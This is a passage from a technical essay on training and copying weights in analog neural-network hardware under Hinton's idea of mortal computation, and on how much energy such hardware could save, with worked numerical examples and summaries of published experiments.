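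This is good evidence that the number of weights alone doesn't rule out perturbation. But it comes from one easy task, and in the same simulations training time rose steeply with the number of classes the network had to distinguish. Oripov and colleagues also cite a 13-million-parameter network that another group trained on simple image tasks by combining perturbation with a separate objective for each part of the network.

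Perturbation has been tested much less in actual hardware. Chips built in the 1990s reached about ten weights before the field turned to digital communication. Wear could be an obstacle, because some memory components survive only a limited number of writes. Averaging over many perturbations before each update cuts the number of writes by several orders of magnitude but lengthens the training. Speed might not be an obstacle, since an analog device that handled a million perturbations per second would get through a billion in about 16 minutes.

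### Physics-aware training

Wright and colleagues keep backpropagation but run the forward pass on the device. For each training example, the operator feeds the data and current weights into it, measures the output and compares it with the target. A computer then propagates the error backwards through an approximate digital model of the device, using the values measured at each layer, and updates the weights.

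In the one-weight example, the measured output at w = 1 is 0.8, which is 0.2 too low. With a model in which the output equals w, the backward pass gives a slope of 2 × (−0.2) × 1 = −0.4. The true slope is −0.32, so the update is a quarter too large but in the right direction. The calculated slope reaches zero only when the measured output is 1. Training therefore settles at w = 1.25 despite the wrong model, whereas training on the model alone stopped at 1. The trained weight again reflects the device's gain, so it is bound to that device.

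Physics-aware training requires a model of the device that is roughly right. If the model had the wrong sign for the gain, every update would make the error worse. In a large network, the slopes calculated from the model must together point in roughly the same direction as the true slopes. This is much easier than building a digital twin that predicts the device's outputs through many layers.

On the vowel task, the method raised the accuracy of the laser apparatus from about 40 to 93 per cent. Wright and colleagues also trained three devices to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard beginner's test. A vibrating metal plate reached 87 per cent, a circuit built around a transistor 93 per cent, and the laser apparatus 97 per cent. The laser apparatus accounted for only part of its result, because the digital layers it worked with could reach about 90 per cent without it. The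 plate did no better than a simple linear classifier, but its network depended on it almost entirely, since removing it reduced accuracy to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

The largest example in the 2024 review by Momeni and colleagues is an optical network with 10,000 parameters. Building the digital model requires physical theory or measurements of the device, and it becomes harder as the device grows. The backward pass also runs on a digital computer, so data must travel back and forth between the computer and the device. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation*, a theoretical paper by Bösch, Gediz and colleagues (2026), still lists both as drawbacks of the method.

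### Forward-Forward

The algorithm that Hinton presented with his hardware proposal uses two forward passes on different data and no backward pass. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, explain how this works for labelled images. The positive data are images paired with their correct labels, and the negative data are images paired with wrong ones. Each layer has its own objective, called goodness, which is typically the sum of its squared outputs. Training adjusts the layer's weights to make goodness high for positive data and low for negative data, which requires the layer to learn which labels belong with which images.

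There are several ways to turn this into a quantity to minimise. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks*, use the loss

L = log(1 + exp(−θ(G₊ − G₋))),

where G₊ and G₋ are the layer's goodness for positive and negative data and θ is a scale factor. With θ = 1, a layer that scores 3 on the positive example and 1 on the negative one has a loss of about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is about 2.13. To classify a new image, the operator runs it through the network once with every possible label and picks the label with the highest total goodness. Recognising a digit therefore takes ten runs.

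The standard algorithm rescales each layer's outputs before passing them to the next layer, to remove differences in their overall size. Otherwise, the next layer could reproduce the previous layer's classification from that size alone, without learning anything new.

Forward-Forward doesn't need to send an error signal back from one layer to another, so an unknown component can sit between two layers without disturbing the training. Within a layer, however, the standard algorithm needs the slope of the units' response to work out how a weight affects goodness, as Momeni and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. Forward-Forward in this form therefore only partly meets Hinton's requirement that learning work on hardware whose properties are unknown.

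One way to learn on hardware whose properties are unknown is to leave the physical system untrained. The system mixes and distorts the input in a fixed way that nobody needs to understand. The operator measures the result and multiplies it by a matrix of trainable weights. Each weight's effect on the matrix's output depends only on these measurements.

In the acoustic experiment, loudspeakers sent vowel data as sound into a two-metre cavity that contained rigid obstacles and electronically controlled membranes, and microphones recorded what came out. The two-layer network classified 94 per cent of the test vowels correctly, about the same as with backpropagation through an ideal model. Training on an imperfect simulation reached only about 60 per cent. A microwave cavity scored about 96 per cent on the vowels, and a system that sent light through an optical fibre scored 97 per cent on MNIST.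 The last two results are weaker evidence for training on real hardware, because the microwave network learned on a digital model fitted to 50,000 measurements and the optical data came from an earlier publication.

The trainable matrix can be an ordinary digital one, but its weights would still be tied to the device because they suit the echoes of one particular cavity. If the algorithm instead trains the conductances of an analog chip, they similarly adapt to that chip's mismatch.

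Because Forward-Forward measures both passes on the device, it can also adapt to changes in the hardware. Momeni and colleagues simulated a six-layer optical network and then randomly altered how its fibres transmitted light. Forward-Forward recovered the lost accuracy after a few more rounds of training. Physics-aware training stayed at around 55 per cent accuracy after even a small disturbance, because its digital model still described the fibres as they were before the change. New measurements would have corrected the model, but collecting them would have taken time and energy.

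More recent work has mostly made Forward-Forward easier to build in hardware. Jaiswal and colleagues use units that randomly output 0 or 1, which certain magnetic components could do efficiently. In software tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this version was nearly as accurate as ordinary Forward-Forward, which they describe as less effective than backpropagation. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) present a method called FFzero in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*. It gives each layer its own objective and estimates the slopes from forward runs alone, as perturbation does, so it doesn't require knowing the units' response. They have so far demonstrated it on a simulated optical network.

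### Equilibrium propagation

Some devices settle by themselves into a state that minimises an energy or a similar quantity, as a network of resistors does when its input voltages are held fixed. To train such a device by equilibrium propagation, the operator lets it settle, pulls its outputs slightly towards the target and lets it settle again. The difference between the two states gives the slope for every weight, so two runs are enough however many weights there are. Pourcel, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Equilibrium Propagation to Lagrangian systems with arbitrary boundary conditions*, point out that the estimate is free of the random noise that perturbation introduces, but that the method is hard to apply to inputs that change over time. Bösch and colleagues describe the knowledge it requires as knowing the model without knowing the parameters. The operator must know what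 kind of law each component obeys, but not the actual conductances, because the measurements already include their offsets and drift. For the same reason, the resulting weights are device-bound. The method also requires any two points in the device to influence each other equally in both directions. According to the 2024 review by Momeni and colleagues, a version running on a D-Wave machine, which is made of many coupled two-state elements, matched software on MNIST with the help of external memory. Tests on reduced images from ImageNet, a much harder photo collection, were simulations.

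### The distance to a large language model

OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. That is 175,000 times as many as a simulated million-weight network trained by perturbation, and 17.5 million times as many as the 10,000-parameter optical network. Nudging GPT-3's weights one at a time would take 175 billion runs for a single update. Training a leading language model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors and uses trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). The physical networks, by comparison, have learned to recognise vowels and handwritten digits.

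Physical hardware would need more than additional components to run a standard language model. Language models rescale the signals between their layers, and in 2023 Momeni and colleagues listed this kind of operation among those that nobody yet knew how to build into physical hardware. A later version of their training method avoids the rescaling that Forward-Forward needs, but a standard language model would still include rescaling of its own. Language models also multiply computed values by one another to relate the words in a text, whereas a crossbar is designed to multiply inputs by stored weights.

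An outside digital computer also does much of the computation in these experiments, including calculating the weight changes. *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "self-learning" for systems whose weights adjust through physical processes alone. Hamiltonian echo backpropagation, one of the best-developed proposals for such a system, ideally requires that the system lose no energy, which rules out ordinary resistors.

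According to the 2024 review by Momeni and colleagues, an ideal training method would need no model of the device, save time and energy compared with digital training, and cope with drift, noise and differences between copies of the hardware. The review finds that no known method has all of these properties, or even one of them perfectly, and that none has matched backpropagation at the scale of modern AI. The advances of 2025 and 2026 in perturbation, Forward-Forward and equilibrium propagation are theory and simulation, so they don't change this conclusion for physical devices.

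If large analog models arrive, engineers might train them in software first and use in-situ methods only to fine-tune them on each chip. Fine-tuning is a much smaller job than learning a language from scratch, though nobody has shown that in-situ methods can fine-tune billions of weights. Most of what the model had learned would be stored in an ordinary digital file, so losing a chip would mean losing only the corrections made on it.

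## Can device-bound weights be copied?

Suppose a chip has to tell which of two inputs is larger. It has two synapses, circuits that each multiply an input by a weight. The weights should be +1 and −1, so that the output is positive when the first input is larger and negative when the second is. But each synapse also multiplies its programmed setting by a gain, which should be 1 but is slightly off because of manufacturing errors. On chip A the gains are 1.25 and 0.80. In-situ training on chip A therefore ends with settings of 0.80 and −1.25, which produce the correct weights: 1.25 × 0.80 = 1 and 0.80 × (−1.25) = −1.

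Chip B has the same design, but its gains are 0.80 and 1.25. For the inputs 1 and 0.8, the correct output is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. With chip A's settings, chip B puts out

(0.80 × 0.80 × 1) + (1.25 × −1.25 × 0.8) = 0.64 − 1.25 = −0.61,

which has the wrong sign.

Someone who knows all four gains can correct this. The product of setting and gain has to be the same on both chips, so

w_B = w_A × g_A / g_B,

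where w is a setting and g a gain. The new settings are 0.80 × 1.25 / 0.80 = 1.25 and −1.25 × 0.80 / 1.25 = −0.80, and chip B puts out +0.2.

Copying the device-bound weights in this example takes a few lines of arithmetic. Weights on real chips are harder to copy because nobody knows the gains in advance and the chips also differ in ways that a gain doesn't describe.

### Weights moved without correction

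Afroz, Sayem and colleagues moved weights between real chips in *On the Sensitivity of Analog Artificial Neural Network Models to Process Variation*. They picked three chips at random from a batch of 40, each with a 30 × 20 array of analog synapses and neurons. The networks had two to six hidden neurons and were trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. The team trained each chip in situ until it classified at least 95 per cent of the points correctly, then loaded its weights into the other two. Accuracy dropped by 30 to 50 per cent. In one case the boundary between the two classes changed so much that accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance level, although both chips came from the same wafer.

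Weights trained in software did just as badly. They scored over 95 per cent in software but between 31 and 61 per cent on the chips, averaging 50. So on this hardware, weights fail on any chip they weren't fitted to, whether they were trained in software or on another chip.

Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, imitated a change of chip by reassigning neurons within a single chip. They used a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, an analog system from Heidelberg University whose neurons communicate by short pulses, and trained its 32 neurons to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. After training, the chip aimed the paddle well enough to catch the ball in 85 per cent of its possible positions. The researchers then froze the weights and shuffled which physical neuron did which job. Performance fell to 47 per cent, and further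 learning brought it back to 81 per cent. Since the neurons shared the same chip, temperature and power supply, the loss must have come from differences between individual neurons.

In another experiment in the same work, the researchers exchanged learning settings, such as the neurons' time constants and voltages, among three chips. Every chip learned Pong with every set of settings, and the researchers suggest that one chip can serve as a drop-in replacement for another. But they did not copy any learned weights, so each chip started from random weights and learned the game over 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds.

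Many other tests move weights from software to hardware, which is usually easier because software weights aren't fitted to another chip's deviations.

In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) trained a network in software to recognise five of the ten handwritten digits at reduced resolution, and it reached 97 per cent accuracy. With the same weights, the analog hardware of the original BrainScaleS system reached 72 per cent. A few dozen rounds of training with the hardware in the loop raised this to 95 per cent and changed the weights only slightly. The loss wasn't all due to mismatch, because the researchers had also converted the network to neurons that communicate by pulses and rounded the size of each weight to one of 16 levels.

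Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal τ-Cell*, varied the mismatch in a simulated circuit of about 600 transistors that sorts iris flowers into three species by four measurements. Its transistors run at very low currents, where current depends exponentially on voltage, so an offset of 5 millivolts changes a transistor's current by about 14 per cent. With offsets of 1.3 millivolts, typical for transistors of the size they chose, the circuit classified 93.3 per cent of the test flowers correctly using weights copied from software. They also tested larger offsets, which represent smaller transistors, on ten simulated circuits each. Median accuracy fell to 86.7 per cent at 3 millivolts and 76.7 per cent at 5. Learning in situ, starting from the software weights, raised the accuracy of the four worst circuits from between 53 and 63 per cent to between 88 and 96 per cent.

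The test set had only 30 flowers, so each counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the medians correspond to 26 and 23 correct answers. The direction of the effect is still clear, because the design stayed the same throughout and the copied weights became less accurate as the transistors matched less well.

### Measuring both chips

The most direct way to copy an analog model is to read its weights, measure how both chips deviate, and rescale the weights for the second chip, as in the two-chip example. The number of weights alone needn't prevent this. On a crossbar, an operator can apply a voltage to one row at a time and measure the current in each column. At a million readings per second, reading 175 billion weights, as many as GPT-3 has, would take about two days. Averaging 100 readings of each weight would reduce the random error from noise tenfold but extend the job to about 200 days. Hardware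 that could read 1,000 columns at once would shorten that to about five hours. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has built a crossbar system of this size.

Reading the weights doesn't have to disturb them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, read memristors a million times and found that their conductances stayed stable. But in some kinds of memory, reading a cell erases it, and reaching the components inside a dense three-dimensional device might require cutting it open. If measuring the original destroys it, the operator can't repeat the measurement to average out noise or check a doubtful value.

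A more serious problem is that components interact. In the two-chip example, each gain affects one weight, so an operator can measure the gains one by one. A large crossbar loses some voltage along its wires, and Wang, Park and Lu point out in *Device Variation Effects on Neural Network Inference Accuracy* that the loss depends on the inputs and on the contents of every cell in the array. Correcting for it would take so much calculation that using the crossbar would be pointless. They avoid the problem by limiting each array to 256 rows and 64 columns. Even an array of that size has 16,384 cells, which form about 134 million pairs. If every pair could interact in its own way, an operator would have to measure the pairs as well as the cells. The circuit that Thompson evolved in the 1990s, whose cells seemed to influence one another without any wired connection, is closer to this case than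 a well-designed crossbar is.

Wunderlich and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in calibrating BrainScaleS-2. Precise calibration requires testing many combinations of parameters on every chip, while a quicker procedure has to assume that the parameters act independently, which leaves systematic errors. Their routine brought the neurons' time constants to within 5 per cent of the target. Calibration was worthwhile even though the chip could learn. In a ball-catching task, the chip caught the ball in 93 per cent of positions after learning with calibrated neurons, compared with 80 per cent without calibration.

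Knowing a component's deviation also doesn't help if nobody can adjust the component. Suppose chip B adds a fixed offset of −0.3 to its output. After rescaling, the inputs 1 and 0.8 give 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the sign is wrong again. On the chips they tested, Afroz and colleagues could tune the range and slope of each neuron's response but not its offset, so they looked for neurons on the second chip with offsets similar to those on the first. With this calibration, the transferred weights averaged about 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and a target of 95 per cent.

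Afroz and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by training. Starting from the calibrated chip and the transferred weights, they trained each neuron separately to reproduce the outputs recorded from its counterpart on the original chip. Then they trained the whole network briefly. In the best case, this took 36 rounds, compared with 1,873 for training the same chip from scratch. Without the calibration, it took 400. The new chip still has to learn, so the method isn't pure copying, and it requires access to the signals inside the original chip.

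Even perfect measurements can be hard to apply or go out of date. Schmitt and colleagues attribute most of the differences that remained between neurons in the original BrainScaleS system after calibration to the memory that stores the neurons' parameters, which holds a slightly different value each time it is programmed. Temperature is a problem especially for optical chips. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that a change of 0.2 °C in their earlier work cut such a chip's accuracy from a theoretical 99 per cent to 67 per cent. If the temperature changes after someone measures the first of two chips, the correction between them may be wrong by the time it is applied.

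Noise and drift, however, harm the original as well as the copy. An analog model that works from one day to the next must either tolerate these changes or be recalibrated regularly. If it tolerates them, a copy can differ from it by the same amount and still work. If it needs recalibration, the same equipment can presumably recalibrate a copy. Fixed deviations that are hard to measure or impossible to adjust are therefore the greater obstacle to copying.

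### Copying through a digital twin

An engineer can build a digital twin, a software model that predicts what the whole device will do for any input and settings, instead of correcting each component. The engineer runs the device on many inputs at many different settings and fits the model to the results. The fitted model captures interactions between components without anyone having to identify them. Distillation, by contrast, trains a new model to match the old one's outputs without modeling how the device works.

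An accurate digital twin of chip A preserves what the chip has learned, because the twin can run on any computer. Because it is digital, it lacks the low energy use that was the reason for building chip A. To move the model to chip B, or to any further chip, the engineer needs a twin of that chip too and then searches in software for settings that make the new twin behave like chip A's.

The twins would have to be extremely good, since even Wright and colleagues' very accurate model of their laser apparatus wasn't good enough to train on alone. Copying would also combine the errors of both twins. A twin is reliable only under the conditions in which its data was collected, and the number of measurements needed to cover all combinations of settings rises steeply with the size of the device.

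Xu and colleagues simulated an optical network that recognises handwritten digits and used it to test a training method based on a partial twin. The method starts with a model of an ideal device and adds six small networks that learn to predict the actual device's errors. Training with the device in the loop but only the ideal model reached 67.7 per cent accuracy. Adding the six networks raised this to 92.3 per cent but more than tripled the training time. When the researchers moved the resulting weights to other simulated devices with different random errors, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent at the highest level of error.

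The twin had helped fit the weights to one device, which made them more fragile. Small changes in the settings raised the error more sharply than they did for weights trained on an ideal model without any device. This is a disadvantage only if someone moves the weights unchanged. An engineer with an equally good twin of the second device could train weights for that device too, but every copy would need its own twin.

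### Training weights that other chips tolerate

Engineers can also look for weights that work on all the chips as they are. The simplest way is to add random errors to the weights during training. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated memory arrays, using networks that classify small photographs. Without countermeasures, the loss of accuracy became unacceptable once the typical programming error exceeded 4 per cent of the cells' range. Training with random errors recovered much of the loss, but the researchers warn that it may not be enough when variation is high and the task is complex.

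They also found that harder tasks leave less room for error. The 4 per cent limit applies to sorting photographs into ten classes. With 100 classes, the same kind of network lost significant accuracy at 2 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the successes below, most of which come from recognising handwritten digits.

Sharpness-aware training, which Xu and colleagues propose, favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights shift slightly. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and two values of it give zero error on the ideal device. Near w = 1 the error is 100(w − 1)², and near w = 3 it is (w − 3)². If a real device shifts w by 0.1, the error becomes 1 at the steep solution and 0.01 at the flat one. To find flat solutions, the training program first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the error fastest. It then calculates the slope there and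 uses it to correct the original weights, which reduces the error in the whole neighbourhood of a solution.

The researchers tested this on a real optical chip that weights light signals with tiny rings. They measured how one ring responds to current and modelled the others as identical, although the rings actually differ. Weights trained in the ordinary way on this crude model should have classified handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy, but they reached only 80 per cent on the chip. Weights from sharpness-aware training reached 97 per cent. When the researchers varied the chip's temperature between 21 and 23 °C, the accuracy of the ordinary weights fell as low as 7 per cent, while the sharpness-aware weights remained accurate.

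Those experiments moved weights from software to a chip, whereas Xu and colleagues simulated moving them between devices. They used the same optical network in which the partial twin had made weights fragile. They trained it with one simulated device in the loop and reached 96.1 per cent accuracy. The same weights still scored 95.2 per cent on other devices with random errors, without any need to measure or retrain those devices. However, only the network's last layer was optical, and ordinary digital layers did the earlier processing.

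Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly (2022), in *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware*, train on a simulated device that is worse than any the factory will make. Their network consists of interferometers, which split light into two paths, delay one of them and recombine the light. Each interferometer has two beam splitters that should divide light evenly. In practice they are typically off by about 2 per cent, enough to degrade a network's accuracy severely. The delay θ determines how the interferometer mixes its inputs, and in an ideal one it can take any value from 0 to π. An interferometer whose splitters have errors α and β, measured as angles, can imitate an ideal one only if

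2|α + β| ≤ θ ≤ π − 2|α − β|.

Larger splitter errors narrow the range of delays θ that an interferometer can produce. Suppose the factory guarantees that no error exceeds ε. Vadlamani and colleagues train a network in which every interferometer has splitter errors α = 2ε and β = 0, which restricts θ to values between 4ε and π − 4ε. In any interferometer from the factory, |α + β| and |α − β| are at most 2ε, so it can reach all of those values. Every chip from the factory can therefore reproduce what the network learns. For example, if ε is 0.05, the worst splitters divide light 45 to 55, and training can use delays from 0.2 to 2.94 instead of the full 0 to 3.14.

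In simulations with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the restriction reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. On a harder set of Japanese characters, accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of what a network with extra corrective hardware achieved, as long as the splitting errors did not exceed 10 per cent, about five times the usual value.

Vadlamani and colleagues describe the transfer as exact, and in their simulations it needs no retraining. It copies the mixing of signals that the network has learned, but not the raw settings. Each receiving chip must still be calibrated to get its own settings, which the operator either calculates from the chip's measured errors or finds with a self-configuration procedure. This is the same rescaling as in the two-chip example, with a guarantee that the second chip can reach the values it needs.

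Wu and colleagues' method of training memristors produced weights that tolerate programming errors as a by-product. Their chip runs the forward pass, and a digital computer calculates the weight changes and adds them up in high precision. The computer reprograms a memristor only when the accumulated change is at least as large as the smallest step the memristor can reliably make. A small network trained on the chip recognised 97.73 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 98.7 per cent in software. The researchers simulated the transfer to other chips by adding random programming errors, typically about 3 per cent of the memristors' range, to this network and to two larger ones that they had trained in simulation. Two of the three networks lost almost no accuracy, and the third lost less than 2 per cent. Networks trained in ordinary software lost much more.

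The errors in this simulation are just below the 4 per cent at which Wang and colleagues found that losses became unacceptable, so the two results agree. Neither shows what would happen on a second real chip, where the circuits around the memristors would also have their own fixed deviations.

The digital computer in this set-up holds a target value for every weight throughout training. After each change to a weight, it programs the memristor, reads the value back and tries again if it is too far off. If the chip breaks, someone can program the stored targets into another chip. The network was therefore never mortal in Hinton's sense, even though every step of its training used an analog chip.

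### How far mortality is a design choice

Some of Hinton's readers have argued online that copying an analog model would be a modest engineering problem. They accept that it would be much harder than copying a file, but they expect a few hundred engineers could solve it in a few years if it ever mattered. A designer could add connections to read the signals between groups of layers, with little effect on size or energy use. An operator could then apply test patterns to the original and the new chip, change one thing at a time, and reconstruct the weights group by group.

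Measurements by Afroz and colleagues partly support Hinton's claim that learned values are useful only on the hardware that learned them. Weights from one chip were useless for classification when loaded unchanged into a second. But combined with calibration and recordings from the original chip, they cut the second chip's training by up to 98 per cent, so they were useful on other hardware even though they weren't sufficient on their own.

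The online readers are probably right that copying is feasible for today's analog chips. Engineers can address each memristor in a crossbar, read it repeatedly and set it to a chosen value. They can also combine several remedies for mismatch. But none of these experiments moved a network trained in situ to a second physical chip at full accuracy without further training on that chip. The transfers between devices that worked without retraining were all simulations, and simulated devices differ only in the ways the researchers thought to include.

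The hardware Hinton had in mind, however, would have wiring that varies in unknown ways from one device to the next. A synapse on chip A might have no counterpart on chip B, so there would be nothing to rescale. Training on a worst-case device wouldn't help either, because it requires a known design and a limit on the errors. Nobody has built a large device of this kind, so the claims that it would be easy to copy and that it would learn well are both untested.

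Before training starts, a designer decides how easily the weights can be copied, and each way of making copying easier has a drawback. By a common rule of chip design, mismatch between transistors is inversely proportional to the square root of their area. Jin and Chaffey's copied weights often failed at 5 millivolts of mismatch and worked at 1.3 millivolts, a reduction that would require transistors with about 15 times the area. Connections for reading internal signals and circuits for adjusting offsets take up space too. Training the weights to tolerate mismatch needs no extra hardware, but it rules out weights that exploit the peculiarities of one chip, as Hinton hoped learned weights would.

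Makers of crossbars and similar chips can largely choose whether their models are mortal. They can avoid most of the mortality by paying for precision, access to individual components, or a digital master copy of the weights. This becomes harder the more a design relies on cheap, irregular components that nobody can measure separately. How many makers would accept mortality depends on how much they save by doing without the precision.

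## How much energy mortal hardware could save

An analog chip of the kind Hinton described would save energy in three ways. It would multiply and add where it stores the weights, so it wouldn't have to fetch them. It would represent numbers as voltages and currents, which takes very little energy if rough answers are good enough. And it could use small, irregular components without correcting their faults, because learning adapts to them.

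Only the use of uncorrected components requires a model to be mortal. A chip can compute in memory and at low precision with weights loaded from a file, which survives if the chip breaks. Published claims about the energy analog hardware saves range from nothing to a factor of ten billion, but most concern weights loaded from software, so they are evidence about analog computing and hardly any of them bear on mortal computation.

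### Fetching the weights

In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) point out that recent hardware uses more energy to fetch a number from memory than to calculate with it. The energy a chip can save by computing in memory therefore depends on how many times an ordinary chip uses each number it fetches.

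Suppose fetching a weight takes 100 units of energy and multiplying by it takes 1. A phone that answers one query at a time uses 101 units per weight, and computing in memory would save the 100 used for fetching. A data centre can process 100 users' queries together, fetching the weight once and multiplying by it 100 times. That takes 200 units, or 2 per query, and computing in memory would save only 1 of those 2. So an analog chip that computes in memory might use about a hundredth of the energy per query of a phone's processor, but half that of a busy server's.

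However, a language model also keeps some data specific to each conversation. As it writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. In a step called attention, it compares the current token with all the keys and combines the corresponding values. Processing several users together doesn't reduce the traffic from loading this data, because none of it is shared between conversations. According to Leroux and colleagues, the keys and values for a single conversation with Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, take up 8 gigabits, and a graphics processor (GPU) has to load all of them again for every new token.

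### Four times the energy for each extra bit

Analog arithmetic uses little energy only at low precision, because of thermal noise. The random motion of electrons makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate with a mean square of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Charging the capacitor to a voltage V takes CV² of energy.

To hold a number with one more bit of precision, the circuit has to distinguish steps half as large, so the typical fluctuation has to halve too. Its mean square must then fall to a quarter. That takes four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy. If the typical fluctuation may be as large as one step, a number with n bits requires

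E = kT · 4ⁿ.

At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the minimum energy for the analog circuit is about 10⁻¹⁸ joules for four bits, 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for eight bits and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for sixteen. At low precision, real circuits use far more than the minimum because they also have to charge wires and run amplifiers. Going from eight bits to sixteen raises the analog minimum 65,536-fold, while a digital multiplier needs only about four times as much energy, because its energy use rises roughly with the square of the number of bits. Averaging repeated analog readings doesn't avoid the steep increase, since it takes four readings to halve the noise.

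Neural networks suit analog circuits because the networks can work with low-precision numbers. The design by Leroux and colleagues uses four bits for inputs, three for stored values and five for outputs. But digital chips can use low-precision numbers too. Momeni and colleagues report in their 2024 review that language models whose weights take only three values can match full-precision models at a tenth of the energy. An analog chip should therefore be compared with a digital chip that also uses low-precision numbers.

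Thermodynamic computing goes further and uses the noise as part of the computation. *Nonlinear thermodynamic computing out of equilibrium* (2024) puts the typical energy scale of such devices at up to about 10 kT, compared with more than 1,000 kT for classical computing, which has to be nearly free of random errors. This is a hundredfold difference per component, but larger networks may not be able to take advantage of it. Of two simulated networks trained without noise, the nine-layer network was more accurate than the three-layer one at low noise. As the noise increased, the nine-layer network failed sooner, before the noise reached the level typical of thermodynamic computing.

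### Getting signals in and out

Most analog chips exchange data with digital circuits, so they need converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into bits. These converters use a lot of power and space, and Ulmann and colleagues warn that they can offset the gains from analog computing.

Wu and colleagues built a memristor chip with arrays of 64 rows and 64 columns. Each array has 64 input converters, and every eight columns share one output converter, so reading all the columns takes eight rounds. One pass through an array performs 4,096 multiplications and needs 64 input and 64 output conversions. If one conversion takes as much energy as 100 analog multiplications, the conversions use as much energy as 12,800 multiplications, or about three-quarters of the total.

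A larger array does more multiplications per conversion, so conversions use a smaller share of the energy. In a 256-by-256 array, that share would fall to 44 per cent. But a larger array also loses more voltage along its wires, which is why Leroux and colleagues keep theirs to 64 by 64. They instead reduce conversions by passing signals between arrays as pulses of varying length and measuring that length only at the end. Momeni and colleagues suggest putting analog networks directly behind a sensor, where the incoming signal is already a physical quantity and needs no encoding.

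### The rest of the system

An analog array takes over only some of a computer's work. Suppose a system uses 100 joules, of which 80 go to operations that a new chip makes 1,000 times cheaper. Those operations now take 0.08 joules and everything else still takes 20, so the total falls to 20.08 joules, about a fifth. In general, if a share p of the energy goes to operations that become s times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

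1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If multiplication uses 80 per cent of a system's energy, making it 1,000 times more efficient cuts total energy use by a factor of 4.98. Eliminating the energy used for multiplication would raise that factor only to 5. To cut total use to a hundredth, the new chip would have to replace the sources of more than 99 per cent of the original consumption, including conversion, memory, communication between chips and cooling. A chip that multiplies 1,000 times more efficiently could therefore cut the electricity bill by almost any proportion, depending on how much of the original energy went to multiplication.

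### Measurements on working hardware

In 2023, IBM published measurements of an analog chip that holds its weights in 35 million cells of phase-change memory, whose resistance depends on how much of the material is crystalline. At best, the chip performed 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, or 0.16 picojoules (0.16 × 10⁻¹² joules) for a multiplication and the addition that follows it. A speech-recognition network of 45 million weights, spread over five chips, came close to the accuracy of its software version. The researchers had trained the network in software and then loaded the weights onto the chips, so the chips achieved this efficiency with a model that was not bound to them.

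A much smaller machine comes closer to Hinton's proposal because it learns within its own circuit. Communications of the ACM describes it as a set of breadboards, about a metre by half a metre, with 32 variable resistors as its learning elements. Stern, one of its developers, says the approach can reduce the energy used for both learning and operation. There is no measured saving so far, because each learning element uses about as much power as Henri, one of the most efficient supercomputers, uses per parameter. A laboratory prototype this small can't show what a purpose-built chip would achieve.

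The estimated savings from training on analog hardware are much larger but less certain. In their review, Momeni and colleagues write that physical systems which perform gradient descent themselves could "potentially" use four orders of magnitude less energy than training on GPUs. They support this with work they also cite for an experiment that trained memristor crossbars by a method similar to equilibrium propagation. That experiment stored the network's states in external memory between the two phases of training. They add that equilibrium propagation will save energy only once it runs without external memory or digital processing. The experiment therefore showed that the training works, but the 10,000-fold saving remains a projection.

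Simon, in the 2026 radio item *Tackling the AI energy problem*, says analog in-memory computing could cut energy use by a factor of 1,000. He reports that researchers at Cornell, IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have adapted backpropagation to correct for the imperfections of analog chips, but says the approach is still a long way from use in AI systems.

Training on the device would probably produce weights bound to that device, so these two claims are closer to mortal computation than the IBM result is. But the expected saving still comes mainly from using the device's physics to do the calculation. The binding is a side effect, and an operator who read out and stored the weights would use hardly any more energy.

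### Projections for language models and image generators

Leroux and colleagues project that their analog circuits would cut the energy used to compute attention by up to five orders of magnitude compared with GPUs, and the time by up to two. Ulmann and colleagues put the energy saving at four orders of magnitude. Leroux's team simulated the circuits and adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to run on them. The circuits' memory cells don't respond in proportion to the stored voltage, and when the team first transferred the weights to a simulation of these cells, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better) rose to 1,757. Rescaling the signals in each layer reduced it to 21, and further training in software lowered it further.

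The comparison covers only attention. The rest of the language model would run elsewhere, and its energy use would limit the total saving. If attention used 30 per cent of a system's energy, cutting that use to zero would save 30 per cent of the total.

This projection is also unrelated to mortality, because the analog cells hold the keys and values of the current conversation, not anything the model has learned. In the silicon version, these decay within milliseconds, and the chip constantly replaces the oldest with new ones. The learned weights that produce the keys and values come from an ordinary digital model.

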